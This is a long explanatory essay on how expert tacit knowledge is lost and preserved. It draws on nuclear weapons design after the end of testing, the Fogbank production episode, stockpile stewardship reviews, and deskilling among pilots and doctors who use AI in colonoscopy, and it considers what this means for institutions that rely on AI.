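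Designers didn't use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier nuclear tests, and they adjusted codes to fit the measurements. They considered a prediction pretty good if the yield (the energy released) came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. One designer explained that several models could fit the same test, and that a model that looked fine in those circumstances might be completely wrong in others.

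Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code they could trust and which small changes in a weapon mattered. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues, who had seen their own predictions tested and knew how such predictions could go wrong.

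The weapons designers had reasons to talk up their own judgement. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and the claim that weapons depended on skills only testing could maintain was a good argument against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, and answer that the minority of staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have liked to argue that the codes were enough. This makes it less likely that the designers were just defending their jobs. But the evidence is still testimony, and nobody had tested whether more experienced designers were better at spotting a code's mistakes.

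The United States stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, which partly showed what happens without tests. Older staff recalled that trust in the codes grew during the pause, especially towards the end, when some senior people left. One of them remarked that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". That trust disappeared when testing resumed, and one test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

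*Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, by the Livermore scientists Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), describes the W52, a warhead from the same period. Los Alamos had to replace one of its materials for safety reasons and could check the new design only with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident of the result that they didn't test it immediately when they were allowed to, and the warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they did test it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield. They had a successful new design within three months. The pause in testing had been short, so inexperience probably wasn't the cause. The failure suggests that experienced people can also trust a calculation too much if nothing ever contradicts it.

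MacKenzie and Spinardi feared that a permanent end to testing would have the same effect on a larger scale, because the codes had become far more refined and could display their results as convincing pictures. New designers would inherit the codes without ever having seen them fail. The same could happen to people who inherit an AI system with a good reputation. In principle, a code's user can look up its equations, which is much harder with a language model.

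MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the weapons would be "uninvented", in the sense that anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them instead of copying them from the files. But they noted that people would still know the task was possible, which would encourage them and save them from some dead ends, and that other industries, such as nuclear power, would have kept some of the relevant skills. They also cautioned that most of the designers they interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons, so simpler ones might depend less on judgement.

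They also thought that uninvention could happen by accident, in a country that kept its weapons but stopped designing and testing them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of deliberately "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

### Knowledge that no single expert has

Designers' judgement is only part of the knowledge in a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi also describe how much depended on machinists' skill, and how often the factories needed a designer's opinion. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month per weapon system about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Some of the knowledge is therefore knowing how to work across specialties. Factory workers have to recognise which flaws are worth reporting, and designers have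 to know how far to rely on the workers' descriptions.

The history of the British bomb fits this picture quite well. The twenty British scientists at Los Alamos had worked in many different parts of the laboratory, and they could clearly list the bomb's components and its principle. But none of them had worked on everything, and their knowledge of how to make some of the components was sketchy, so even together they brought home only part of the laboratory's knowledge.

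An institution can keep all its star scientists and still lose knowledge if a machinist or chemist they relied on leaves. It could even lose knowledge when nobody leaves, if a reorganisation stops people talking to one another. This makes it harder to decide which jobs an AI can safely take over. A specialist's tasks may be routine enough to automate, but three other groups may depend on asking that specialist whether something looks right, and a list of the specialist's duties probably wouldn't include this.

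Skills can also change instead of vanishing, which makes their loss harder to measure. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The tools are good, but nobody can be sure whether the archaeologists have recovered the old skill or invented a new one. This doesn't matter for most purposes, as long as people can tell whether the product is good enough.

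### Why a specification is never complete

A country that keeps old weapons eventually has to rebuild parts of them, which tests how good its records are. In 1987 six members of Congress requested a study by Ray Kidder, a scientist at Livermore, on whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture could keep the US stockpile reliable without explosive tests. The laboratory's director announced that Livermore would also produce its own report. In that report, Miller and colleagues gave a qualified yes for the short term, while experienced people were still around, and a definite no for the long term.

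According to Miller and colleagues, no industry can make exact copies of older systems. No two batches of a material are the same, suppliers close or stop making a product, and new safety rules forbid old processes. Parts that count as equivalent are never exactly the same, and improved parts may fail in new ways. The people doing the work are different too.

Better documents would help, but in the report's words, "a perfect specification has never yet been written". Plant workers learn to fill the gaps, and specifying everything about every product and process would be an infinite task. Collins had made a similar point using algebra. Someone solving equations has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, but that a capital *X* may mean something else. A list of such rules would never be finished, and applying it would take still more unwritten knowledge.

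One example in the 1987 report is a cruise missile warhead. Engineers made small changes between the final development version and the production version, and judged each of them harmless. Just three years after the last full test of the development version, a test of the production version gave a lower yield than expected. The known changes couldn't explain this, singly or together. Miller and colleagues concluded that something else must have changed that they hadn't known they needed to specify. This happened even though the documents were new and the laboratory still had plenty of experienced designers.

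Livermore wanted nuclear testing to continue and asked Congress to support more of it, so the report's prediction that expertise would fade within a few years of a ban deserves some suspicion. Its observations about specifications are easier to accept, since they apply to other products too and don't depend on whether one favours testing. Miller and colleagues slightly weaken their own case by saying that engineers had fixed most problems in the stockpile without any nuclear test, because people with test experience could judge which changes mattered. That is a good argument for keeping such people, whatever one thinks about testing.

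### Fogbank

Some years later, the US government itself had to relearn a forgotten process. Fogbank is a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories and plants, was starting to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed new Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how plants made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production facilities had shut down in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

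NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the programme. It planned to open a new factory by March 2005, so that workers would have two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, they would practise in the pilot plant, and NNSA would consider developing a substitute that was easier to make.

The new factory opened about a year late. Its schedule had been unrealistic from the start, and the W76 programme manager had no authority to settle a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other warheads. When it resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. They did less pilot work than planned, however.

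NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this assumption is often wrong. NNSA also had better reasons. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had been proven in nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time couldn't show conclusively that a substitute would work exactly the same way.

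In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It made production a priority for laboratories and plants across the country, in an effort called "Code Blue", but still missed its deadline. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, and in the meantime the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

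| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready, including its technicians' skills | $24 million |

This is a lot of money for one material, but only about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA estimated in 2009 for the whole W76 programme. The delay was probably more serious, and it could have been worse if the Navy had needed the new warheads urgently.

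### Lost expertise or bad management?

Some people used the Fogbank affair to argue that the United States couldn't maintain its old warheads indefinitely and should design new ones. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* disagrees and argues that NNSA only had to give Fogbank production some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) blames poor planning and managerial incompetence at least as much as the lack of trained staff, and notes that production had been successful since spring 2008.

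In August 2009, NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it. It said that it had needed to rebuild a production line from scratch, that this is always difficult with a complex material, and that the retirement of experienced staff had made it harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the full response.

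Spinardi (1998) observes in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that disagreements about the content and significance of tacit knowledge align with social interests. The Fogbank dispute is a good example, since all of these groups had something to defend.

The critics are right that the delay was largely avoidable. GAO notes that the new factory's one-year delay almost exactly matches the delay of the whole programme. But NNSA needed two years of practice, a pilot plant and possibly a substitute because it no longer had people who could make the material. The lost expertise would have made this extra work necessary even if everything had gone to plan, and bad management then added to it. NNSA is also right that new factories have problems at first. Its claim that it never lost the knowledge is harder to believe, especially since Los Alamos published an article about the affair that same year titled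 "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

None of the decisions that led to this loss was obviously foolish. NNSA explains that production ended in the early 1990s, when the last warhead that needed Fogbank was complete and nobody had yet planned to refurbish the W76. There was then little reason to keep the factory, and without it experienced staff had no work on which to train successors. The loss caused no trouble until somebody needed the material again, and by then most of the people who could have prevented it had gone. An institution that lets AI take over a task could easily lose its expertise in the same way, because it wouldn't miss its former experts while the AI kept producing acceptable results.

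### The detail that nobody had known

The problem with the new batches involved an impurity, according to NukeWatch's summary of the Los Alamos article. Historic Mysteries, a popular history website but not an authoritative source, gives a fuller explanation. It reports that the new plant used cleaning processes that hadn't existed when Fogbank was first made. These removed a substance from the raw materials that had caused a necessary impurity in the finished product. Once the scientists understood this, they could control the quality of Fogbank much better than their predecessors, who hadn't known that the impurity was important.

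If this explanation is correct, nobody had ever known the crucial fact, so nobody could have forgotten it. Like the builders of the TEA lasers, the original Fogbank workers could make a good product without knowing quite why it was good. Better records of their process might have helped, but only if someone had thought to record how clean the ingredients were. The retired workers couldn't have explained the problem either, though one of them might have noticed that the new ingredients looked different. The people who solved it learned more about the material than its original makers had known.

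Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted a magazine issue to its extensive efforts to preserve, protect and share knowledge, which include a research centre and new forms of training in weapons work. Good archives make the laboratory less likely to lose what people could write down. But an archive can't supply a fact that nobody had noticed, and an AI model trained only on the archive would start with the same gap.

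NNSA at least had the advantage of a visible failure. Fogbank had to meet certain requirements, and when the new batches had problems, people at the plant could see that something was wrong before they knew what it was. With a faulty simulation, there is often no visible sign that anything is wrong.

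## How have weapons laboratories kept their judgement without nuclear tests?

Until 1992, US weapons designers could check a simulation by exploding a device underground and comparing the result with their prediction. They have worked without such tests since then, which makes their laboratories a natural experiment in how well experts' judgement survives without its strongest test. The experiment is imperfect, because the government paid for other checks and many veterans of the tests stayed for years afterwards.

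### A prediction and its author's change of mind

In their 1987 report to Congress, Miller and colleagues warned that scientific judgement could fade within three to five years of a test ban, as they believed it had during the pause of 1958 to 1961. Eventually, no weapons designers would be left who had checked their predictions against a nuclear test. People without that experience would then have to decide which changes in ageing or rebuilt weapons mattered, which the three scientists called "a script for failure".

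They pointed out that even experienced designers made mistakes. The W68, a remanufactured warhead for submarine missiles, had given a lower yield than its designers predicted, and nobody had worked out why. A third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, only a nuclear test had revealed the problem.

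Miller and colleagues also doubted that computers could ever replace tests, because errors in the early stages of a simulation made the later stages less accurate. Measurements from inside an explosion were rarely good enough to show which part of the model was wrong.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later took a less pessimistic view of the same history. In *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, part of a 2002 study of a test ban, the committee judged that almost all these problems either could have been corrected without a nuclear test or came from too little testing during development. Every failure had also appeared within three years of the weapon entering the stockpile. If that is right, the record is mainly evidence of early faults in new weapons and is weaker evidence about old ones.

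In 1992, George Miller told Congress that it would be imprudent to accept tighter limits on testing until the laboratories had found ways to keep the weapons reliable and to stop expertise and judgement from eroding. By November 2025, he had retired as Livermore's director and changed his mind. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), he concludes that the United States does not currently need nuclear tests to maintain high confidence in its warheads. He says the laboratories have found ways to keep the weapons reliable, but he does not explicitly say they have found ways to stop expertise and judgement from eroding. Two of the three major risks he still sees concern people's skill and judgement.

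### What replaced the tests

Designers learned less from nuclear tests than one might expect. Little information escapes from the inside of an exploding weapon, so they could work out the yield and a few other general features but rarely learned why a device had behaved as it did. The devices they tested often differed from the deployed weapons, and they tested each design far too few times to calculate how often it would fail. But a test could show that a confident designer was wrong, and Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that tests "force people to ask the right questions".

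The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and weapons designers still compare their computer codes with the records. They used to fit the codes to the test results by adjusting "knobs", numbers that stood in for poorly understood processes. As the National Research Council explains in *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), nobody could guarantee that settings for a new weapon would still suit it once it had aged or received replacement parts.

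The laboratories have therefore been replacing adjustable settings in their codes with better physics. According to Miller, designers once needed different settings for different tests within the same family of weapons, whereas a modern code can often match all the tests in a broad category without much adjustment. Matching many tests at once is a harder check to pass than fitting one at a time, but no single approach can yet reproduce the whole archive of test results. Designers also know the old results before they start, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

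Losing the tests may even have improved designers' understanding. From the 1960s onwards, simulations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. This problem became important to solve after 1992, because designers could no longer rely on new test data. Scientists eventually solved it by combining theory, better simulations and experiments.

New data come from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In hydrodynamic tests, explosives crush a mock-up in which other materials replace the nuclear ones. Subcritical experiments use real nuclear material but can't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Staff can also directly measure how explosives have aged. Designers told the National Research Council that experiments had become too slow and expensive. A hydrodynamic test could take months or years and cost millions of dollars, which they blamed partly on the many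 approvals they needed.

Computing has improved much more than experiments. Miller estimates that supercomputers have become ten million times as powerful in thirty years. Simulations can now include physics that designers knew was important but once had to leave out, as well as details of how the factory actually built a weapon.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore, crushes small capsules of fusion fuel to create some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion. Miller also values it as a training ground where people learn to question their assumptions. In 2013, the National Research Council recommended letting weapons designers run implosion experiments there. Designers who run them have to predict what a capsule will do and then see whether they were right, which is the kind of practice nuclear tests used to provide.

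NIF's first campaign to ignite its fuel ended in failure in 2012, although simulations had suggested that it would work, and ignition took until December 2022. Sharp and Wood-Schultz (2017), in *Stockpile stewardship in the light of national ignition campaign experience*, treat the failed campaign as a warning about warheads, because any programme without a proven way to reveal failures carries an uncontrolled risk. Miller sees the later success as a reason to trust the same methods. The warning seems more relevant, since NIF's scientists succeeded only after experiments had repeatedly proved them wrong, and nobody can run such experiments on a complete warhead. But today's warheads descend from designs that had worked in nuclear tests, whereas no earlier capsule had ignited at NIF.

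Miller and colleagues had already recommended much of this programme as a precaution in 1987. They asked for better hydrodynamic facilities, more computing and a large machine for fusion research, but thought these measures could only slow the loss of expertise. The programme is expensive, and NIF alone costs about $400 million a year to operate, out of an NNSA budget of about $3.3 billion for research, testing and engineering.

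### The annual assessment

President Clinton ordered a yearly review of the stockpile in 1995, as a safeguard in case the country joined a test ban, and Congress later made it law. GAO, which described the process in 2007, found that each round took about 14 months. The main steps are:

1. **Design teams.** Staff take randomly selected weapons apart, inspect them and test the parts. For each type of weapon, the responsible team combines these findings with simulations and experiments in a technical report.
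2. **The other laboratory.** Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so experts at one can review the other's work. NNSA may also form a team at the rival laboratory to do its own calculations and experiments, with access to all the test data.
3. **Red teams.** Each laboratory has an internal team whose job is to challenge the assessment. It must include experts from the other two laboratories (the third is Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts).
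4. **Strategic Command's panel.** A separate group of experts advises the head of Strategic Command, which plans the use of the weapons. It questions everyone involved at a conference lasting about a week, then gives its own opinion of each weapon.
5. **Letters to the President.** The three laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command each report whether a nuclear test is necessary and which tests might be useful. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments but must pass on the reports unchanged.

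A director who has doubts can therefore report them to the President without a superior toning them down. The directors must also disclose anything that makes it harder to assess the weapons accurately. Miller says every step he saw was extremely intense, and the reviewers were true peers who had done independent work on the same questions.

According to GAO, the red teams could interview staff without telling management, but they had no budgets of their own and couldn't run experiments. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the red team's findings. Most members of Strategic Command's panel had retired from the laboratories or the armed forces, or had held positions with major defence contractors. Few other people would know enough to do the job, but people with such similar careers may miss the same problems.

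### Comparing margins with uncertainties

To decide whether a weapon will work, Los Alamos and Livermore keep a common "watch list" of the factors most critical to its performance. For each factor, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure (the margin) and how wrong that estimate could be (the uncertainty). They want the margin to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

Modern warheads explode in two stages, and the first has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage needs at least 8 units of energy and the simulations predict 10. The margin is 2. If the prediction could be off by 0.5, then:

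M / U = 2 / 0.5 = 4

If ageing lowers the predicted energy to 9 and an unfamiliar replacement material raises the uncertainty to 0.8, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The weapon still works in the simulation, but with much less room for error. At a ratio below 1, the weapon could fail even if the uncertainty estimate were correct.

A 2009 review by the National Academies called this method sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories' list of critical factors and margins was incomplete and that the method relied on expert judgement. Experts have to choose the factors, estimate U from limited data and decide how large a ratio is large enough. The calculation can't reveal a problem caused by a factor missing from the list, such as whatever reduced the yield of the W68. Designers who trust a simulation too much will also tend to underestimate U, which makes the ratio look better than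 it is.

Laboratories can rely less on good judgement by increasing the margin. If the first stage in the example produced 14 units instead of 10, the designers could be badly wrong about U and the weapon would still work. Critics have argued that a larger margin requires more nuclear material, which could make a weapon less safe. Miller replies that there are other ways to increase the margin, and that the laboratories have used them whenever necessary.

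### What stayed weak

The *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the deployed warheads. JASON expected that methods like those already in use could extend the warheads' lives by decades with no loss of confidence. But it was concerned that an unstable programme, a sense that the mission had lost importance and a worsening work environment threatened the expertise that stewardship relied on. It also thought that inspections of stockpiled weapons were becoming inadequate.

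JASON did not give the lack of nuclear tests as a reason for its concern about expertise. The National Academies committee had similarly concluded in 2002 that the lack of new weapons to develop made it harder to recruit and keep staff than the lack of tests did. In 2013 the National Research Council was impressed by the younger designers, but shared a concern that analysing the same old weapons might not preserve the ability to design. As with Fogbank, the skills most at risk were those the laboratories had no current work for.

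Meanwhile, the designers with test experience were retiring. Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* reports that Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, estimated the number of government scientists with testing experience to be in the low to mid-teens. All of them were due to retire within about five years. D'Agostino left NNSA in 2013, so those five years have passed, and most of the judgements that Miller and colleagues worried about now presumably fall to people who have never seen a nuclear test of their own work.

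It is hard to tell how much the veterans managed to pass on. An official quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* says the material needed for the annual assessment is "all captured in the data". Dixon (2014), an adviser at Livermore, is less sure, and points out in *The Artisanal Nuke* that the veterans didn't write everything down. Both could be right, since the archive may hold every measurement without recording what made an experienced designer suspicious of one.

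Livermore's current director, Kim Budil, still calls retaining knowledge a significant challenge as the people who designed and built the stockpile retire. Her chapter in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025) proposes a "digital thread", a connected digital record that follows a weapon throughout its life. She also wants the laboratories to update weapons regularly instead of replacing them every few decades, partly to keep staff proficient. Regular updates seem more likely than a digital record to preserve tacit knowledge, because they give staff something to practise on.

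Miller thinks the skills needed for major modifications have atrophied. He considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories themselves, and asks whether the people making judgements understand what they don't know. This risk matters more now than it did in 2009, because the laboratories are beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested. Their good record since 1992 comes mostly from an easier task, refurbishing weapons that had passed nuclear tests.

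### The case for testing again

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, agrees that critical skills have atrophied and adds that warhead developers are "overly dependent on computer simulation". It recommends more experiments and prototypes, so that inexperienced designers can push the limits of a design and develop judgement. One of its analysts, the former Pentagon official Mark Schneider, goes further and argues for resuming tests. His September 2025 paper, *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, prompted Miller's assessment.

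Schneider compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first. He argues that the laboratories have developed vested interests and that certification has become a "quasi-political exercise". He also says that nobody has shown that they can predict how weapons will perform in their present, aged state, and that nobody can without nuclear tests. In his view, a small test programme would be cheaper and more convincing, and could be run for what NIF costs each year.

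Miller answers the cost argument well by noting that the United States spent $548 million on nuclear testing in 1985, about $1.65 billion in today's money and around four times NIF's annual budget. Stricter regulations would probably raise the cost further. The comparison with aircraft is also weak, because even during the testing era almost no weapon underwent a nuclear test in the form the military would have used.

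Schneider's argument about prediction is harder to dismiss. Miller accepts that nobody has tested any of the stockpiled weapons at their current age. He replies that laboratories can measure the effects of ageing directly or in scaled experiments, then compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin. That is reasonable if scientists have identified all the important effects, but only a full test could reveal that a combination of supposedly harmless changes had caused a failure.

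Even so, a few tests might not improve designers' judgement much. Miller expects a demonstration test would probably succeed and could make people more overconfident. He thinks a large programme that attempted difficult designs and allowed some to fail would cure overconfidence, but considers it unnecessary and too expensive at present. With almost any check, people learn little about the limits of their knowledge if they are almost certain to pass.

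The dispute became more urgent in October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. Goodman and Mallin write in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that the announcement was a surprise and seemed to get several important facts wrong. Schneider (2026) defends the decision in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, mainly by citing US allegations of secret Russian and Chinese tests. He argues that even very small nuclear explosions help scientists assess a weapon's reliability. Miller considers the smallest ones a poor use of money compared with good subcritical experiments. In May 2026 Schneider wrote that the United States had conducted only subcritical tests since 1992.

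### Why the record is hard to judge

Outsiders can't settle this argument because most of the relevant data are classified. Congress receives the annual assessments only in classified form, and Miller says most of stewardship's successes remain secret too. The public documents show that the laboratories have a careful procedure, but not how often a red team changed anyone's mind.

Most of the people with access to the secret data also have ties to the institutions they are judging. Miller spent his career at Livermore and once managed the programme that built NIF. His conclusions matched the laboratory's interests both in 1987, when it wanted to continue testing, and in 2025, by which time it had large facilities meant to make testing unnecessary. This doesn't make him wrong, and to his credit he calls for an extensive outside review with access to the secret data. The last such review he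 knows of took place in 1999.

The most serious limitation is that nobody has exploded an aged warhead to check the assessments. The experts would probably have issued three decades of favourable reports whether they had kept their judgement or slowly lost it without noticing. However, engineers can still freely test the large majority of a typical US weapon's roughly 6,000 components, because these lie outside the nuclear package.

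On the public evidence, the 1987 prediction looks too pessimistic about keeping old designs in service. The laboratories found and resolved problems long after the three to five years had passed, and JASON, an outside advisory group, broadly agreed with their conclusions. But veterans of the tests were around for much of that time. The laboratories have a much shorter record without them, and it includes little experience with new designs.

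### Losing a test or losing the scientists

When the weapons laboratories lost nuclear testing, they still had people who could devise other checks, notice when those checks disagreed and argue about why. An institution that replaced its scientists with AI would lose the people who know what an odd result means, even if it kept every test. It would also usually be trying to save money, whereas the US government spent billions of dollars to make up for one missing check.

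Stewardship is better evidence about using AI to assist scientists who stay. Like the weapons designers, those scientists would depend on a model they can't fully test, and would need experiments that could prove their own predictions wrong. They might be better off than the designers, since in many fields people can check an AI's answer against reality far more often than anyone can test a warhead.

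The second laboratory may be the hardest part for other institutions to copy. Livermore can challenge Los Alamos because the United States pays two groups of people to know how to design nuclear weapons. A manager using AI to reduce staff costs would see the second group as the obvious first cut.

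## Do trained experts lose skill when they work with AI?

An expert who works with AI loses practice a little at a time, whenever the tool does something the expert would otherwise have done. This is harder to notice than what happened to nuclear weapons designers, who lost their tests all at once. Psychologists were worried about the same effect from automation in factories and cockpits more than forty years ago.

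### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial processes controlled by computers. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong. But physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may no longer be able to control the process as well. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

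Operators' knowledge of how the plant works also fades. People easily recall only what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators gain this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one by one. Bainbridge thought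 the operator could at most be asked to judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable.

Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of how much skill people lose or how fast. Researchers have since measured some of this in airline pilots, who spend much of their working lives supervising an autopilot.

### Which skills pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems on or off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to move the controls) turned off.

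They still flew quite well by hand. During the arrival phase, with both systems off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying. They strayed off course only once. The differences in this phase were small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers asked the pilots to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

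Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. But they cite a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but skills such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

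Pilots' skill at flying by hand can also decline. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. These findings may be compatible with the 747 results, because Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations and could have missed a slight loss of precision. It is also hard to separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often.

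Attention may matter as well as practice. Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7 per cent during fully manual flying. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was working. Perhaps pilots who supervise attentively keep more of their skill, but weaker pilots might also be more inclined to daydream.

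### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, and doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first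 100 colonoscopies after the change to allow time for doctors to get used to the tool.

| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

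Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. He and his colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and were then less motivated, focused and responsible when they decided without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used such software, but they didn't measure motivation or attention in their own study.

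### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

This was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients may also have been different. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

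The last row of the table is hard to explain by deskilling alone. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection rates, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before they started using it. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, something lowered detection even when the doctors were using AI. That could be lost skill, but it could also be lower-risk patients or a busier schedule.

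The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, almost 40 per cent, fell by 12 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result is followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so if the doctors did get worse, they mostly missed the less dangerous growths.

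In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other things, such as inspecting more of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmful only if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or misleading. Reallocation is a possible explanation, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Romańczyk and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials to test whether the effect is real.

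### What happened in Norway and Japan

A trial published in June 2026 found no significant loss of skill among doctors who worked with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of the six improved between the first and last phases, and three got worse. The less experienced doctors didn't decline significantly either.

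Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, it would be closer to a lapse in vigilance than to a lost skill.

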